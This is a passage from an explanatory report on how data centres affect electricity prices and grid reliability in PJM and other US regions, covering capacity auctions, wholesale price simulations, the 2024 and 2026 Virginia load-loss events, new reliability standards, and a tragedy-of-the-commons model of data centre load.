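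Supply did change a lot. Generating capacity within PJM fell from 198.7 GW for 2021/22 to 186.1 GW for 2025/26 as old plants closed, a loss larger than all the data centre load in the 2025/26 forecast. In the auction for 2025/26, PJM began to count plants more strictly. Owners offered 171 GW of capacity, which counted as 136 GW, compared with 154 GW that counted as 149 GW a year earlier. PJM also lowered its requirement, which offset part of the effect.

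In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and their co-writers at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that errors in PJM's model of its own reliability needs cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They rebuilt the model to reach this figure, but outsiders can't easily check it because SemiAnalysis, which sells energy data, shares the method only with subscribers. PJM's own explanation, in its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, is that data centre load surged while supply chains were slow.

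The E3 review by Beer and colleagues lists other causes of higher bills, such as gas prices and storm protection. These affect what households pay for fuel and wires, but they have much less to do with how many megawatts PJM needs at its peak, so they do little to rebut the monitor's findings about capacity.

### From the auction to a household bill

Customers will also pay less than $16.4 billion. PJM points out that many utilities own plants or have long contracts with plant owners, so not all their customers pay the auction price. If a utility buys capacity for its customers at $325 and sells its own plants' capacity at $325, the payments offset each other, leaving only the cost of those plants.

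For a household without any such protection, the calculation is short. Suppose that it accounts for 3 kW, or 0.003 MW, of PJM's peak load:

0.003 MW × $28.92 × 30 days = $2.60 a month

0.003 MW × $325 × 30 days = $29.25 a month

If the household's utility owns half the capacity that its customers need, and regulators credit customers with the plants' earnings, the second figure falls to about $15, plus the cost of keeping the plants. The monitor estimates that 38% of the charges for 2027/28 came from data centres that did not yet exist. The unprotected household would pay about $11 a month for those data centres that year.

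The example fits PJM's estimate reasonably well. The rise from $269.92 to $329.17 would cost the household $5.33 a month, or 4% of a $1,600 annual bill. Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* reports that PJM expected that auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5–5%, depending on how suppliers and states passed on the cost.

The jump also appears in what utilities and other suppliers paid in 2025. According to the monitor's records, the average cost of capacity rose from $4.16 per MWh in May to $18.12 in June, when the first high price took effect. That increase is about $12 a month for a household that uses 29 kWh a day. The worked example gives a larger increase for the same date, mostly because the average includes large customers, who use power more steadily and have a smaller share of the peak for each kilowatt-hour.

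Total wholesale costs in PJM rose from $55.52 to $82.67 per MWh that year. Energy accounted for $16.69 of the increase and capacity for $9.48, and more than half of the rise in the energy price came from fuel. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that total costs rose a further 46%, to $56.7 billion, in the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August. Data centre load made up 9% of that total, compared with 38% of the latest capacity charges.

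### Simulating the market hour by hour

Energy made up 60% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025 and capacity 16%, so data centres' effect on hourly energy prices also matters. The fullest estimate comes from *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis. They revised the paper in April for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, where economists discuss work in progress.

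Their simulation covers 3,368 coal, gas and oil units in the contiguous United States. They calculate each unit's running cost from its fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance and pollution permits. For every hour from 2021 to September 2025, in each of 22 regions, they add units, starting with the cheapest, until they meet the demand left over after wind, solar, hydro and nuclear generation. The price is the running cost of the last unit needed. They then subtract the data centres' load and repeat the calculation.

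A new data centre's effect on the wholesale price depends heavily on the hour. In 2025 the average running cost per MWh was $31 for coal units, $47 for gas and $356 for oil. In a hypothetical region with 10 GW of coal, 4 GW of gas and 1 GW of oil plants at those costs, a new 1 GW data centre would leave the price at $31 on a mild night with demand of 7 GW. On a hot afternoon with demand of 13.5 GW, it would bring the oil plants into use and raise the price from $47 to $356 for everybody who buys in that hour.

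Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres have already raised wholesale electricity prices by 2–6%, averaged over the country and the year. By late 2025 this came to $0.50–2.00 per MWh, depending on how hard the data centres run. Some regional increases were much larger, at about $5 per MWh (more than 10%) in Virginia and the Carolinas and about $4 in the Pacific Northwest. Prices rose by less than $1 in Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres, probably because developers have built so many power plants there.

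When power prices rise, buyers pay plant owners more than the cost of the extra fuel, because plants with low running costs also receive the higher price. In the central scenario, data centres added $34.4 billion to payments for power from 2021 to September 2025. Plant owners kept $12.6 billion of this as profit, including $5.6 billion in competitive markets, where no regulator returns it to customers.

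Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices in 2028 will be about 20% higher with a moderate build-out of data centres, and about 50% higher if developers open everything they have announced and run it at full power all the time. They call the second case highly improbable. The 20% figure is more useful because only part of what developers announce gets built on time. Kay and colleagues treat energy as about half of a retail price, so a 20% wholesale increase would add roughly 10% to a bill, or $160 a year for a household paying $1,600.

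Changes in supply could raise or lower these figures. Kay and colleagues mostly assume that the same plants open and close whether or not data centres are built. When they assumed instead that a quarter of new plants depended on data centres, the price effect was about 10% smaller by late 2028. Keeping coal plants open past their closing dates lowered prices in a few regions and raised emissions. Slower construction of wind and solar farms increased the effect on costs.

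The simulation reproduces each unit's actual past output fairly well over a year (a correlation of 0.86) and less well from hour to hour (0.63). It leaves out transmission limits inside each region, the cost of starting plants and any attempt by owners to push up prices. The range of estimates is wide mainly because only two thirds of the data centres report their power capacity, and none reports how much of it they use. Kay and colleagues also hold the flow of power between regions fixed. When they let plants across a wider area supply the load, the effect in Virginia and the Carolinas shrank substantially, while prices rose in some neighbouring regions. The national estimate is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single region.

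### Why the wholesale and retail studies disagree

Most comparisons of states found lower retail prices where demand grew, while the simulations find higher wholesale prices. The results differ partly because the main state studies use data up to 2024, and the first high capacity price took effect in June 2025. PJM also used to have more spare capacity. Its reserve margin for 2020/21 was 23.3% against a target of 15.5%, so new customers could use existing plants and share their cost. For 2028/29, the margin will be 14.7% against a target of 20%.

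The two kinds of study also measure different prices. Retail prices average the cost of everything a utility has built over decades, while the wholesale price at any moment depends on the most expensive plant the market needs. A new data centre can therefore lower the average cost of wires while raising the wholesale price of power.

In the April version, Kay and colleagues work out which effect wins. They assume that data centres need no new equipment at all, which is generous to them. Bills fall only if fixed costs make up at least this share of the bill:

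minimum fixed share = (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η)

Here d is the growth in electricity use that data centres cause, and η is the percentage by which supply increases when the wholesale price rises by 1%. If d is 10% and η is 0.9, the minimum is 1.1 ÷ 2.0, or 55%. The wholesale price rises by about 11% and the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls by about 9%, and at 55% the two effects cancel out. If supply responds much less, with η at 0.2, the minimum rises to 85%.

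Kay and colleagues estimate that fixed costs must make up at least 56% of the retail price for bills to fall in the median region, and more than 80% in many regions. If energy now accounts for about half of the retail price, fixed costs are also about half, so bills in the median region would rise slightly. In the example that Watten and colleagues used for 2014 to 2016, wholesale power made up only 4 of the 12 cents that customers paid. Other costs made up the remaining two thirds, which was enough for new demand to lower the average price.

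The test overstates the cost to customers in regions where utilities own their plants, because those customers pay the average running cost, which rises more slowly than the market price. This fits the pattern in PJM, where states with utility-owned plants had some protection from the 2025 increases. It also helps explain why Columbia University's June 2026 review found causes that vary by region instead of a single national effect.

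The latest auction also imposes a cost that comparisons between states miss, because households in PJM states with few data centres face the same $325 price as those in Virginia. PJM has already set these prices up to May 2029, at about eleven times the 2024/25 level, but their effect on retail bills will depend on how much of its supply each utility owns or has under contract.

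## Records of grid disturbances and power shortages

Data centres can make a grid less reliable by adding to the shortage of power plants behind PJM's capacity prices, by disconnecting without warning, and by disturbing the voltage that reaches their neighbours. These problems leave different evidence and need different remedies, though public debate often treats them as one.

| Problem | What happens on the grid | What a household may notice |
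|---|---|---|
| Too little supply at peak | Demand nears the most that plants can deliver, and the operator lowers voltage or cuts off customers | A brownout, then a rolling blackout |
| Sudden loss of load | Data centres disconnect, plants briefly produce too much, and frequency and voltage rise | Usually nothing, or flickering lights near the sites |
| Poor power quality | Voltage dips, oscillates or loses its smooth waveform | Flickering lights, motors that hum or run hot |

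Brownouts usually come from a power shortage. An operator that is running out of supply can lower the voltage by a few per cent so that heaters and older light bulbs draw less power. A heater's power varies with the square of the voltage, so a 5% reduction cuts its draw by about 10% (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). An overloaded local line can also cause an unplanned brownout in one neighbourhood. A sudden loss of load raises the voltage. A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage nearby, but normally for less than a tenth of a second.

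### Virginia, 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on a Wednesday, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Dominion Energy, the local utility, blamed overheating from badly tightened bolts. Protective switches isolated the line in 33 to 50 milliseconds, as designed. Grids deal with such faults routinely, but this one led to the largest sudden loss of load in PJM's history.

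According to PJM, data centres drawing 2,970 MW first switched to backup power, and the voltage on the lightly loaded lines rose. The high voltage then caused the loss of another 1,099 MW of demand. Demand across PJM fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators reduced the output of power plants and switched equipment to lower the voltage. Within nine minutes they brought the imbalance between supply and demand back inside its limit, compared with the 30 minutes allowed by the applicable standard. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

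*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides published with Dominion's preliminary findings, gives a second-by-second timeline. The frequency of the current rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz. In Dominion's area alone, load fell by 3,869 MW, or 22%, in about a minute. Lines lose less voltage when they carry less current, and capacitor banks, which raise voltage to support heavy loads, were also switched on in the area. Some of these banks disconnected automatically, and operators disconnected others. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

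The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, about 290 MW more than the fall in PJM's total. PJM also recorded its lowest load at 7:56:45, nearly a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave. The clocks may differ, or some sites may have returned before others left.

Dominion's switches automatically tried to restore the line several times, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. By Dominion's timeline, the first wave came three seconds after one of these attempts and the second wave ten seconds after the last. Repeated dips may therefore have caused some of the load loss that PJM attributes to high voltage.

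Neither PJM nor Dominion has said how much of the lost load came from AI computing. Northern Virginia's data centres also handle a lot of ordinary internet traffic, and their protective equipment responds the same way whatever the servers are computing.

### Settings that are safe for one building

A data centre's UPS moves the servers to batteries within a fraction of a cycle whenever the incoming voltage leaves a set range. Switching has almost no downside for the owner, while a crash can interrupt many customers' work. An owner who considers only one building therefore has good reason to set the UPS to switch to batteries early and back to the grid late.

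When a 50 MW site disconnects from a 100 GW grid, demand falls by 0.05% and power plants adjust easily, but 76 such sites disconnecting within two minutes remove 3.8 GW of demand. Sites are likely to disconnect together because they are close enough to be affected by the same voltage dip and because companies reuse electrical designs across campuses. If the remaining sites also disconnect at high voltage, each disconnection makes the next more likely, since losing demand raises the voltage.

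In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that utilities set their switches so that the one nearest a fault opens first, but the thousands of switches in data centres are not coordinated this way. Savalia wants the industry to coordinate its settings before regulators impose them, which would also suit data centre companies. But his account of the technical failure follows an investigation by NERC, the reliability organisation, into a similar event in 2024.

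On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on another 230 kV line in Dominion's area. Because many faults clear by themselves, utilities program their switches to reconnect a line automatically. This fault was permanent, so reconnecting the line caused more short circuits, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal.

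Many data centres had equipment that counted such dips to detect an unreliable grid. After three within a minute, it typically kept the site on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW of demand lost that day disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The utility's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counters were both reasonable, but nobody had checked how they would interact.

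| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Failed lightning arrester | Conductor pulled from its sleeve |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Recovery | Frequency settled in 4 minutes | Imbalance back within its limit in 9 minutes |
| Return of the data centres | After hours, for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

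Between these events, on 17 February 2025, data centres in Dominion's area dropped about 1,500 MW in a similar way. In the eastern United States, the loss of load grew two and a half times in two years, and the rise in grid frequency doubled. The faster return of load in 2026 suggests that some owners had changed their equipment or procedures since 2024, though different sites may simply have disconnected.

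The grid absorbed all three losses, but the next one could happen under worse conditions. In July 2026, PJM had nearly 100 GW of demand and many plants that could reduce their output. On a mild spring night, more of the running plants would already be near their minimum output.

Texas has smaller but more frequent events. Shaver (2026), in *Data Centers Are Already Stressing the Grid. Regulators Are Playing Catch-up*, counts 26 sudden losses of demand there in two years. Shaver works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, and does not give the size of each event. Savalia cites NERC's finding that the Texas count has risen since 2023 with no sign of improvement. The state runs its own grid, much smaller than the eastern one, so a loss of the same size changes its frequency more. NERC has also investigated cryptocurrency mines that disconnected during voltage dips,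 further evidence that the problem lies in the power equipment and not in AI computing.

### Power swings during training

A data centre can disturb the grid while it stays connected, because a large training cluster's demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts every few seconds. Large grids naturally oscillate at around 0.5 Hz, or once every two seconds, with generators in one region speeding up slightly while those in another slow down. Demand that swings in time with these oscillations can amplify them. Faster swings can match the natural vibration of a turbine's shaft and wear it out.

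The effect of a load swing depends on the size of the system that absorbs it. If a 1 GW campus drops and restores half its load every few seconds, the change is 0.5% of demand on a 100 GW grid. If the campus runs on its own turbines, they have to halve and restore their output at the same rate.

This may explain why most reports of damage concern the data centres' own equipment. Bloomberg interviewed more than three dozen power specialists for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026). Several said cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centres. One said turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where xAI later installed batteries to smooth the load. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, said some batteries had to be replaced within months or even weeks.

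Many of the people quoted in Malik's article sell equipment that smooths power, including the source of the claim that a 1 GW site can briefly draw 1.5 GW. The article gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how common the damage is. But the accounts come from several countries and fit what engineers would expect when machines built for steady loads are exposed to rapid swings.

Data centre owners have a strong reason to prevent equipment failures, which stop their own computing. A person who finances data centres told Bloomberg that some sites run only about 80% of the time. By contrast, a data centre that disconnects during a voltage dip protects its computing and leaves the grid operator to deal with the consequences.

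Power swings that reach other customers would be harder to trace. Planners simulate a new load before it connects, but their models may not be reliable. Malik reports that NERC examined models of more than 33 GW of operating data centres and judged about three quarters of the models inadequate to represent rapid changes. A utility may therefore approve a data centre without reliably knowing how its demand will behave.

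### Voltage in nearby homes

The most detailed evidence from homes comes from Ting Labs, whose 1.4 million sensors monitor household electricity. On 22 July the sensors first recorded a disturbance at 7:56:09, the same second that Dominion's timeline shows the line opening. They recorded deep voltage dips across much of northern Virginia and Maryland, then a broader rise after the data centres left the grid. The strongest effects lasted about two minutes.

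The broken line caused the first dips, which households would have felt even with no data centres nearby. The later rise happened because data centres disconnected from the grid. Ting Labs says the event affected about 100 million homes, but for most of them the effect was a frequency change of 0.092 Hz, or 0.15%, which is too small to disturb ordinary appliances. Large voltage changes occurred mostly in Virginia and Maryland.

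Ting Labs sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in persuading utilities that they need more measurements. On the main facts, though, its data match those of PJM and Dominion. Dominion said its operators had returned the system to normal within minutes, and Ting Labs also stresses that the grid recovered. Shaver adds that utilities received complaints about flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators and air conditioners. These complaints are plausible evidence of a brief disturbance, but they don't establish lasting damage.

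A broader concern is that data centres distort the waveform of nearby homes' electricity every day. Alternating current normally follows a smooth curve, but equipment that converts it to direct current can draw it in uneven pulses, and the resulting distortion can overheat motors and transformers. The sensor evidence from 22 July covers voltage and frequency during one event, so it is of little use in judging this claim. A good test would compare the same homes before and after a data centre opened, with similar homes elsewhere as a control. A map of distortion would not be enough, because data centres are often near cities and industry, which have other sources of distortion.

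### Have data centres caused blackouts?

Some campaigners say shortages have already begun. After many people lost power in the heat of the 2026 Independence Day weekend, the Consumer Federation of America blamed "unchecked large energy users such as hyperscale data centers" in a press release, *CFA Issues Dire Warning Regarding Coming Energy Supply Shortage* (2026). The release included no data on where the outages happened or what caused them.

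Operators' records suggest that most of those outages probably happened because heat overloaded local transformers and lines, which can black out a street while the region has power to spare. Demand in PJM reached a record in early July, and Dominion's area set its own record of 25,192 MW on 3 July, when the temperature reached 100°F (38°C). PJM told data centres and other large users to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, but it never asked them to switch or had to use its emergency authority to make data centres do so, according to Hoplamazian in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. An operator short of supply would almost certainly have used those generators before cutting off households.

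The emergency authority comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The US Energy Department has generally used it to let power plants exceed their pollution limits during heat waves and cold snaps. In January 2026, during a large winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began issuing orders that also let grid operators order large customers to switch to their own generators. Between May and late July, the department issued six such authorisations, some of them extensions of earlier orders, for PJM and Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana. Neither operator had used them on data centres by late July.

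The orders are still evidence of strain. PJM asked for this authority during the winter, in May and twice in July, and it probably would not have done so if it had expected ample reserves. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, considers the orders "probably a win-win" because data centres can keep computing while everyone else avoids an outage. People living near the data centres may breathe dirtier air, however, because emissions during these emergencies do not count towards a site's limits.

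The July disturbance showed how much load backup generators can take over. The 3.8 GW that left the grid that morning was more than half of the 6.8 GW shortfall in PJM's latest capacity auction. When a switch to generators is ordered, unlike in July, the grid operator knows the load is about to leave and can adjust power plants in advance.

Winter Storm Fern severely tested the power supply in January 2026. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that federal regulators and NERC reviewed that winter's cold weather and concluded that better preparation and power transfers between regions had helped operators avoid planned blackouts. Power plants also failed much less often than in earlier storms. Ice and wind can still cut power to many homes by bringing down local lines, but these outages do not come from a shortage of generation and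 have little to do with data centres.

*Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC's assessment of 18 November 2026 describes the grid as better prepared for the coming winter than a year earlier. NERC warns, however, that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short of power in extreme weather if gas pipelines or transmission lines reach their limits. Data centres add to demand in those hours, but NERC's immediate concern is whether fuel and power can reach the places that need them.

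There is good evidence that data centres have reduced reserves, but none of these records shows a household losing power because data centres had used up the supply. This does not prove that the risk is small, since PJM has less capacity than it wants for the years ahead and good preparation may not be enough in a worse storm.

Shaver's argument about sudden disconnections is stronger, because the events happened and regulators agree about the danger. But Shaver goes too far in calling widespread blackouts inevitable if standards come late. Shaver also compares the 1.5 GW lost in 2024 with up to 30 GW of data centres that might escape new rules in the Midwest, and concludes that the risk there could be 20 times greater. That would require every data centre from Minnesota to Louisiana to disconnect at once. A line fault lowers the voltage only in the surrounding area, so the danger depends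 mostly on how much load is close together.

### From alerts to enforceable standards

NERC's reliability standards have applied to the organisations that own and run the grid, which have to register, but data centres have not had to. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, to utilities and grid operators. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains the draft that its board considered in April, which lists seven "essential actions". Planners should collect data centres' protection settings and study the stability of their areas every year. Utilities should test new sites, where possible by changing their voltage by at least 10% with the computers installed and running. They should also install fault recorders and work with owners on equipment that stays connected through brief faults (ride-through). Other actions cover reviews when a site grows or changes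 its use, corrections to the grid, and direct communication between operators and data centres.

According to the draft, the alert does not oblige utilities to take these steps and carries no penalty for failing to, although Shaver describes them as mandatory. Recipients only had to acknowledge it and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC had issued a milder alert in September 2025 and found from the replies that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

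On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file its first enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. FERC expects the rules for registering data centres by the same date, and NERC must submit a work plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already proposed the December date, so the order mainly made a voluntary timetable compulsory.

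The first standards cover connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models, according to Wharton's slides. They will not require data centres to ride through faults, but NERC expects minimum ride-through rules to follow in 2027. NERC's members approved the first set in October, and *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the threshold as 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kV or more. Savalia cites a draft that would have applied from 20 MW and 60 kV.

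PJM has separately pursued ride-through requirements. In June, FERC ordered PJM to show that its rules dealt adequately with large loads. In September, Egan and Choi (2026) presented a proposal that would require large data centres to stay connected through specified changes in voltage and frequency. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that both NERC and PJM sent proposals to FERC in November.

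| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC Level 3 alert | Seven recommended actions for utilities and operators | Issued in May, with replies due in August |
| Texas ride-through rule | Large electronic loads on the Texas grid | In force since 1 August |
| NERC's first standards | Connection requirements and modelling data | Filed with FERC in November |
| PJM's proposal | Ride-through for large data centres | Filed with FERC in November |
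| NERC's ride-through standards | Minimum performance during voltage and frequency disturbances | Expected in 2027 |

Existing sites are the hardest part of the problem. PJM's September draft (2026) gave separate transition terms to data centres that had started a connection study or signed a connection agreement before 1 November 2026. Existing sites would have to meet the full requirements if they changed substantially or grew to 50 MW or more. The buildings that disconnected in July were already running, so how soon the danger in northern Virginia falls will depend largely on how strict the transition terms are. Savalia acknowledges that some existing equipment cannot ride through faults and could take years to replace.

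The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, faced the same choice. In June it planned to apply future NERC requirements to data centres built after October 2026 and to existing ones that expanded by more than 25 MW. Shaver reports that a month later, after comments from companies or groups it did not name, MISO said it would "manage" existing sites separately. In September MISO proposed its own reliability requirements for loads above 50 MW, with a separate class for those with at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

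Engineers have solved a similar problem with wind and solar farms, which used to disconnect during minor faults because manufacturers had set the electronics too cautiously. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for these farms in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, made the same comparison after the July event and said that data centres "should not disconnect from the grid."

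## The theory of the commons applied to data centres

An owner who sets a data centre to switch to batteries at the first voltage dip protects one building but adds a small risk for everyone else on the grid. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is the best-known account of how such costs can grow until everyone is worse off, including the people who cause them.

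### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, imagined a pasture open to any number of herdsmen. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the loss from the grass it eats, because all the herdsmen share that loss. Each herdsman therefore always gains by adding another animal, and together they ruin the pasture. Pollution works the same way, except that a factory puts waste into a shared resource instead of taking something out. The factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it up.

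Hardin expected appeals to conscience to fail, because people who respond to them leave more of the resource to people who don't. He preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his examples include taxes and parking meters as well as bans. He also argued that the harm an act does depends on the state of the system at the time. PJM's reserves for 2020/21 were well above its target, so a new 100 MW site did little harm to others. The same site would do more harm in 2028/29, when reserves will be well below the target.

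Hardin's main aim was to argue for limits on the freedom to have children, a position few readers now accept. Economists had also analysed the problem of the commons before him. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note in their reassessment of Hardin that Gordon and Scott usually get the credit for first stating it in modern form. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus beyond the cost of fishing. New boats keep joining as long as the average catch is worth more than the average cost, so the surplus goes on boats, fuel and labour.

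Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that Hardin was wrong to blame growing demand for a limited resource, whereas Gordon and his successors blamed the absence of exclusive rights. Two users are enough to cause waste if neither can keep the other out, and they can waste a resource's value without exhausting it. Applied to data centres, Hardin's diagnosis suggests limiting their number, while Gordon's suggests deciding who has a right to scarce capacity and letting the holders pay for it or sell it.

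### Four shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom helped to define a common-pool resource by two properties. It is hard to keep people from using it, and whatever one person uses is no longer available to others. National defence has only the first property, and a loaf of bread has only the second.

Under this definition, the resource may belong to a state, a company, a village or nobody. Hardin's tragedy also requires open access, with no effective limit on what each user takes. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained that economists had confused open access with common property, which a defined group shares.

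| Resource | Hard to keep users out? | Does one use leave less for others? | Limit on use in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Few limits on carbon dioxide |
| Aquifer | Yes, if many people own land above it | Yes | State water rights |
| Spare grid capacity | Easy physically, hard legally | Yes, once lines or substations fill up | Connection studies and queues |
| Reserve margin | Yes for households, less so for large sites | Yes, near the peak | Suppliers must buy capacity |

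The atmosphere is closest to Hardin's pasture. A 100 MW site that causes 400,000 tonnes of emissions a year adds roughly 0.001% to the world's carbon dioxide, so its owner bears almost none of the harm. Voluntary purchases of clean power can also draw on a shared supply. *At the Crossroads*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), warns that companies may buy clean power that already exists and leave gas plants to serve everyone else. Nitrogen oxides from a turbine are an externality but hardly a commons problem, because the harm falls on identifiable neighbours who can demand a permit or sue.

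An aquifer is a clear example of a common-pool resource, since each well lowers the water level for the others. Access can still be limited, as Oregon does by controlling pumping at The Dalles. Treated water from a town's mains is easier to protect because the town can refuse a new customer or charge for new works.

A utility is physically able to refuse to connect a data centre, but American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) helps to explain why this duty matters. She and Edella Schlager divided property into five rights: to enter, to take something out, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell any of these rights. Schlager found that fishers who could enter, take and manage were able to organise themselves, and that those who could also exclude outsiders did more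 to regulate and invest in their fishery. On a power grid, a data centre may enter and take, and the utility manages, but nobody fully holds the right to exclude. Kiesling (2026) adds a physical reason, which is that everyone's power flows interact on the same network, making it hard to define who owns which part of its capacity.

The queue for grid connections has also become a commons. Duplicate requests cost developers little but make everyone behind them wait longer, because grid operators have to study how each project would change power flows. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress) identifies these studies, rather than a lack of energy, as the bottleneck. *The Promise and Perils of Exclusion in Electricity Governance* (Kiesling, Knowledge Problem) puts the queue at over 2,600 GW of proposed projects.

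Kiesling also disputes the usual description of reliability as a public good. On a mild day, one more customer makes no difference to the others, but on the hottest afternoon of the year that customer may use power that others need. A grid operator cannot limit a rolling blackout to households whose supplier bought too little capacity. PJM therefore requires every supplier to buy enough capacity for its customers' peak plus a reserve (Resources for the Future, *Reforming Resource Adequacy Practices and Ensuring Reliability in the Clean Energy Transition*). This rule limits access to the reserve but cannot create plants, and PJM's latest auction still fell short.

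Unlike a house, a large data centre often has its own substation, so the grid operator can cut it off without affecting anyone else. The reserve margin is a commons for such sites mainly because the rules give them the same claim on scarce power as every other customer.

### A model with five firms

Economists describe the pasture with a simple game. Suppose that N firms each choose how much load to build. Firm i builds x_i, and the total is X. Each unit of load is worth b to the firm that runs it and costs cX, so the cost per unit rises with the total. Firm i earns

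x_i × (b − cX)

If the firms acted as one, they would choose X to maximise X(b − cX), which gives

X = b ÷ (2c)

A firm that decides alone earns b − cX on an extra unit, but the extra unit also raises the cost of the x_i units it already runs, by c each. It stops building when

b − cX − c × x_i = 0

It takes no account of the higher cost of the other firms' units. Adding this equation up over all N firms gives the total load at which none of them wants to change:

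X = Nb ÷ (c(N + 1))

With b = 100, c = 1 and five firms, the total is 83.3, while the best total for the group is 50. The firms' joint surplus is 1,389 (83.3 × 16.7), compared with 2,500 (50 × 50) at the best total.

An agreement to stop at 50 would be fragile. Each firm would run 10 units and earn 500. If one added a unit, it would earn 11 × 49 = 539, a gain of 39, while the other four would lose 10 each. Every firm has the same incentive, and once all have acted on it, each earns 278.

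| Number of firms | Total load | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 1,389 |
| 20 | 95.2 | 454 |
| Unlimited | 100.0 | 0 |

Two firms already waste part of the surplus, as Karpoff says, and an unlimited number waste all of it, as in Gordon's fishery.

A single firm achieves little by holding back. If one of the five firms cut its load from 16.7 to 10 and kept it there, each of the others would profit by growing from 16.7 to 18. Total load would fall only from 83.3 to 82, and the firm that held back would earn 180 instead of 278. Karpoff quotes two US government biologists who described the same problem among Alaska's salmon canners in 1919: "Whatever he spares for spawning purposes, his competitors will thankfully accept".

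So far the firms have paid all the costs themselves. Now suppose that households pay half, through their electricity bills. Each firm's cost per unit falls to cX/2, and total load doubles to 166.7:

firms' earnings = 166.7 × (100 − 83.3) = 2,778

households' cost = 166.7 × 83.3 = 13,889

total surplus = 2,778 − 13,889 = −11,111

The firms do better than before, although each unit of load now costs 166.7 and is worth only 100. An agreement among the firms would not solve this, because together they would choose a load of 100, earn 5,000, and leave households with a cost of 5,000.

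A charge per unit of load can restore the best total of 50. The charge would have to be 40 when the firms bear all the costs and 70 when households bear half. Issuing 50 tradable rights, each allowing one unit of load, would have the same effect.

The half share is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The model also assumes that costs rise with every unit of load. On a grid with plenty of spare capacity, a new customer can lower everyone's rate by sharing the fixed costs, as most comparisons of American states found for the years up to 2024. Then c would be negative, and firms would build too little from their neighbours' point of view. PJM's recent capacity prices suggest that c is now positive there. Whether data centres create a tragedy of the commons therefore depends on the grid and the year.

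### Rivalry between developers

The model treats the value of a unit of load as independent of what rivals build. In the race for the best language model, part of the value comes from being ahead. Suppose that each firm also gains 20 for every unit by which its load exceeds its rivals' average. Total load then rises to

5 × (100 + 20) ÷ 6 = 100

and the joint surplus falls from 1,389 to zero. All five firms have expanded equally, so none is ahead and none collects the extra gain.

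Rivalry makes demand harder to restrain even when data centres pay the full price of electricity. With rivalry, a charge of 40 would leave the load at 66.7 instead of 50, and regulators would need a charge of 60 to bring it down to 50. The figure of 20 is invented, and in reality some of the gain from a race reaches the public as better models.

The race also affects how quickly firms use power. To finish sooner, a developer trains a model on more chips, which takes the same energy but more grid capacity. Knowledge Problem's *You Can't Just Plug in a Data Center* observes that developers care intensely about "speed to power" and arrive faster than utilities can build. Utilities could more nearly keep pace with the steel mills and smelters they used to serve.

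### States, utilities and users

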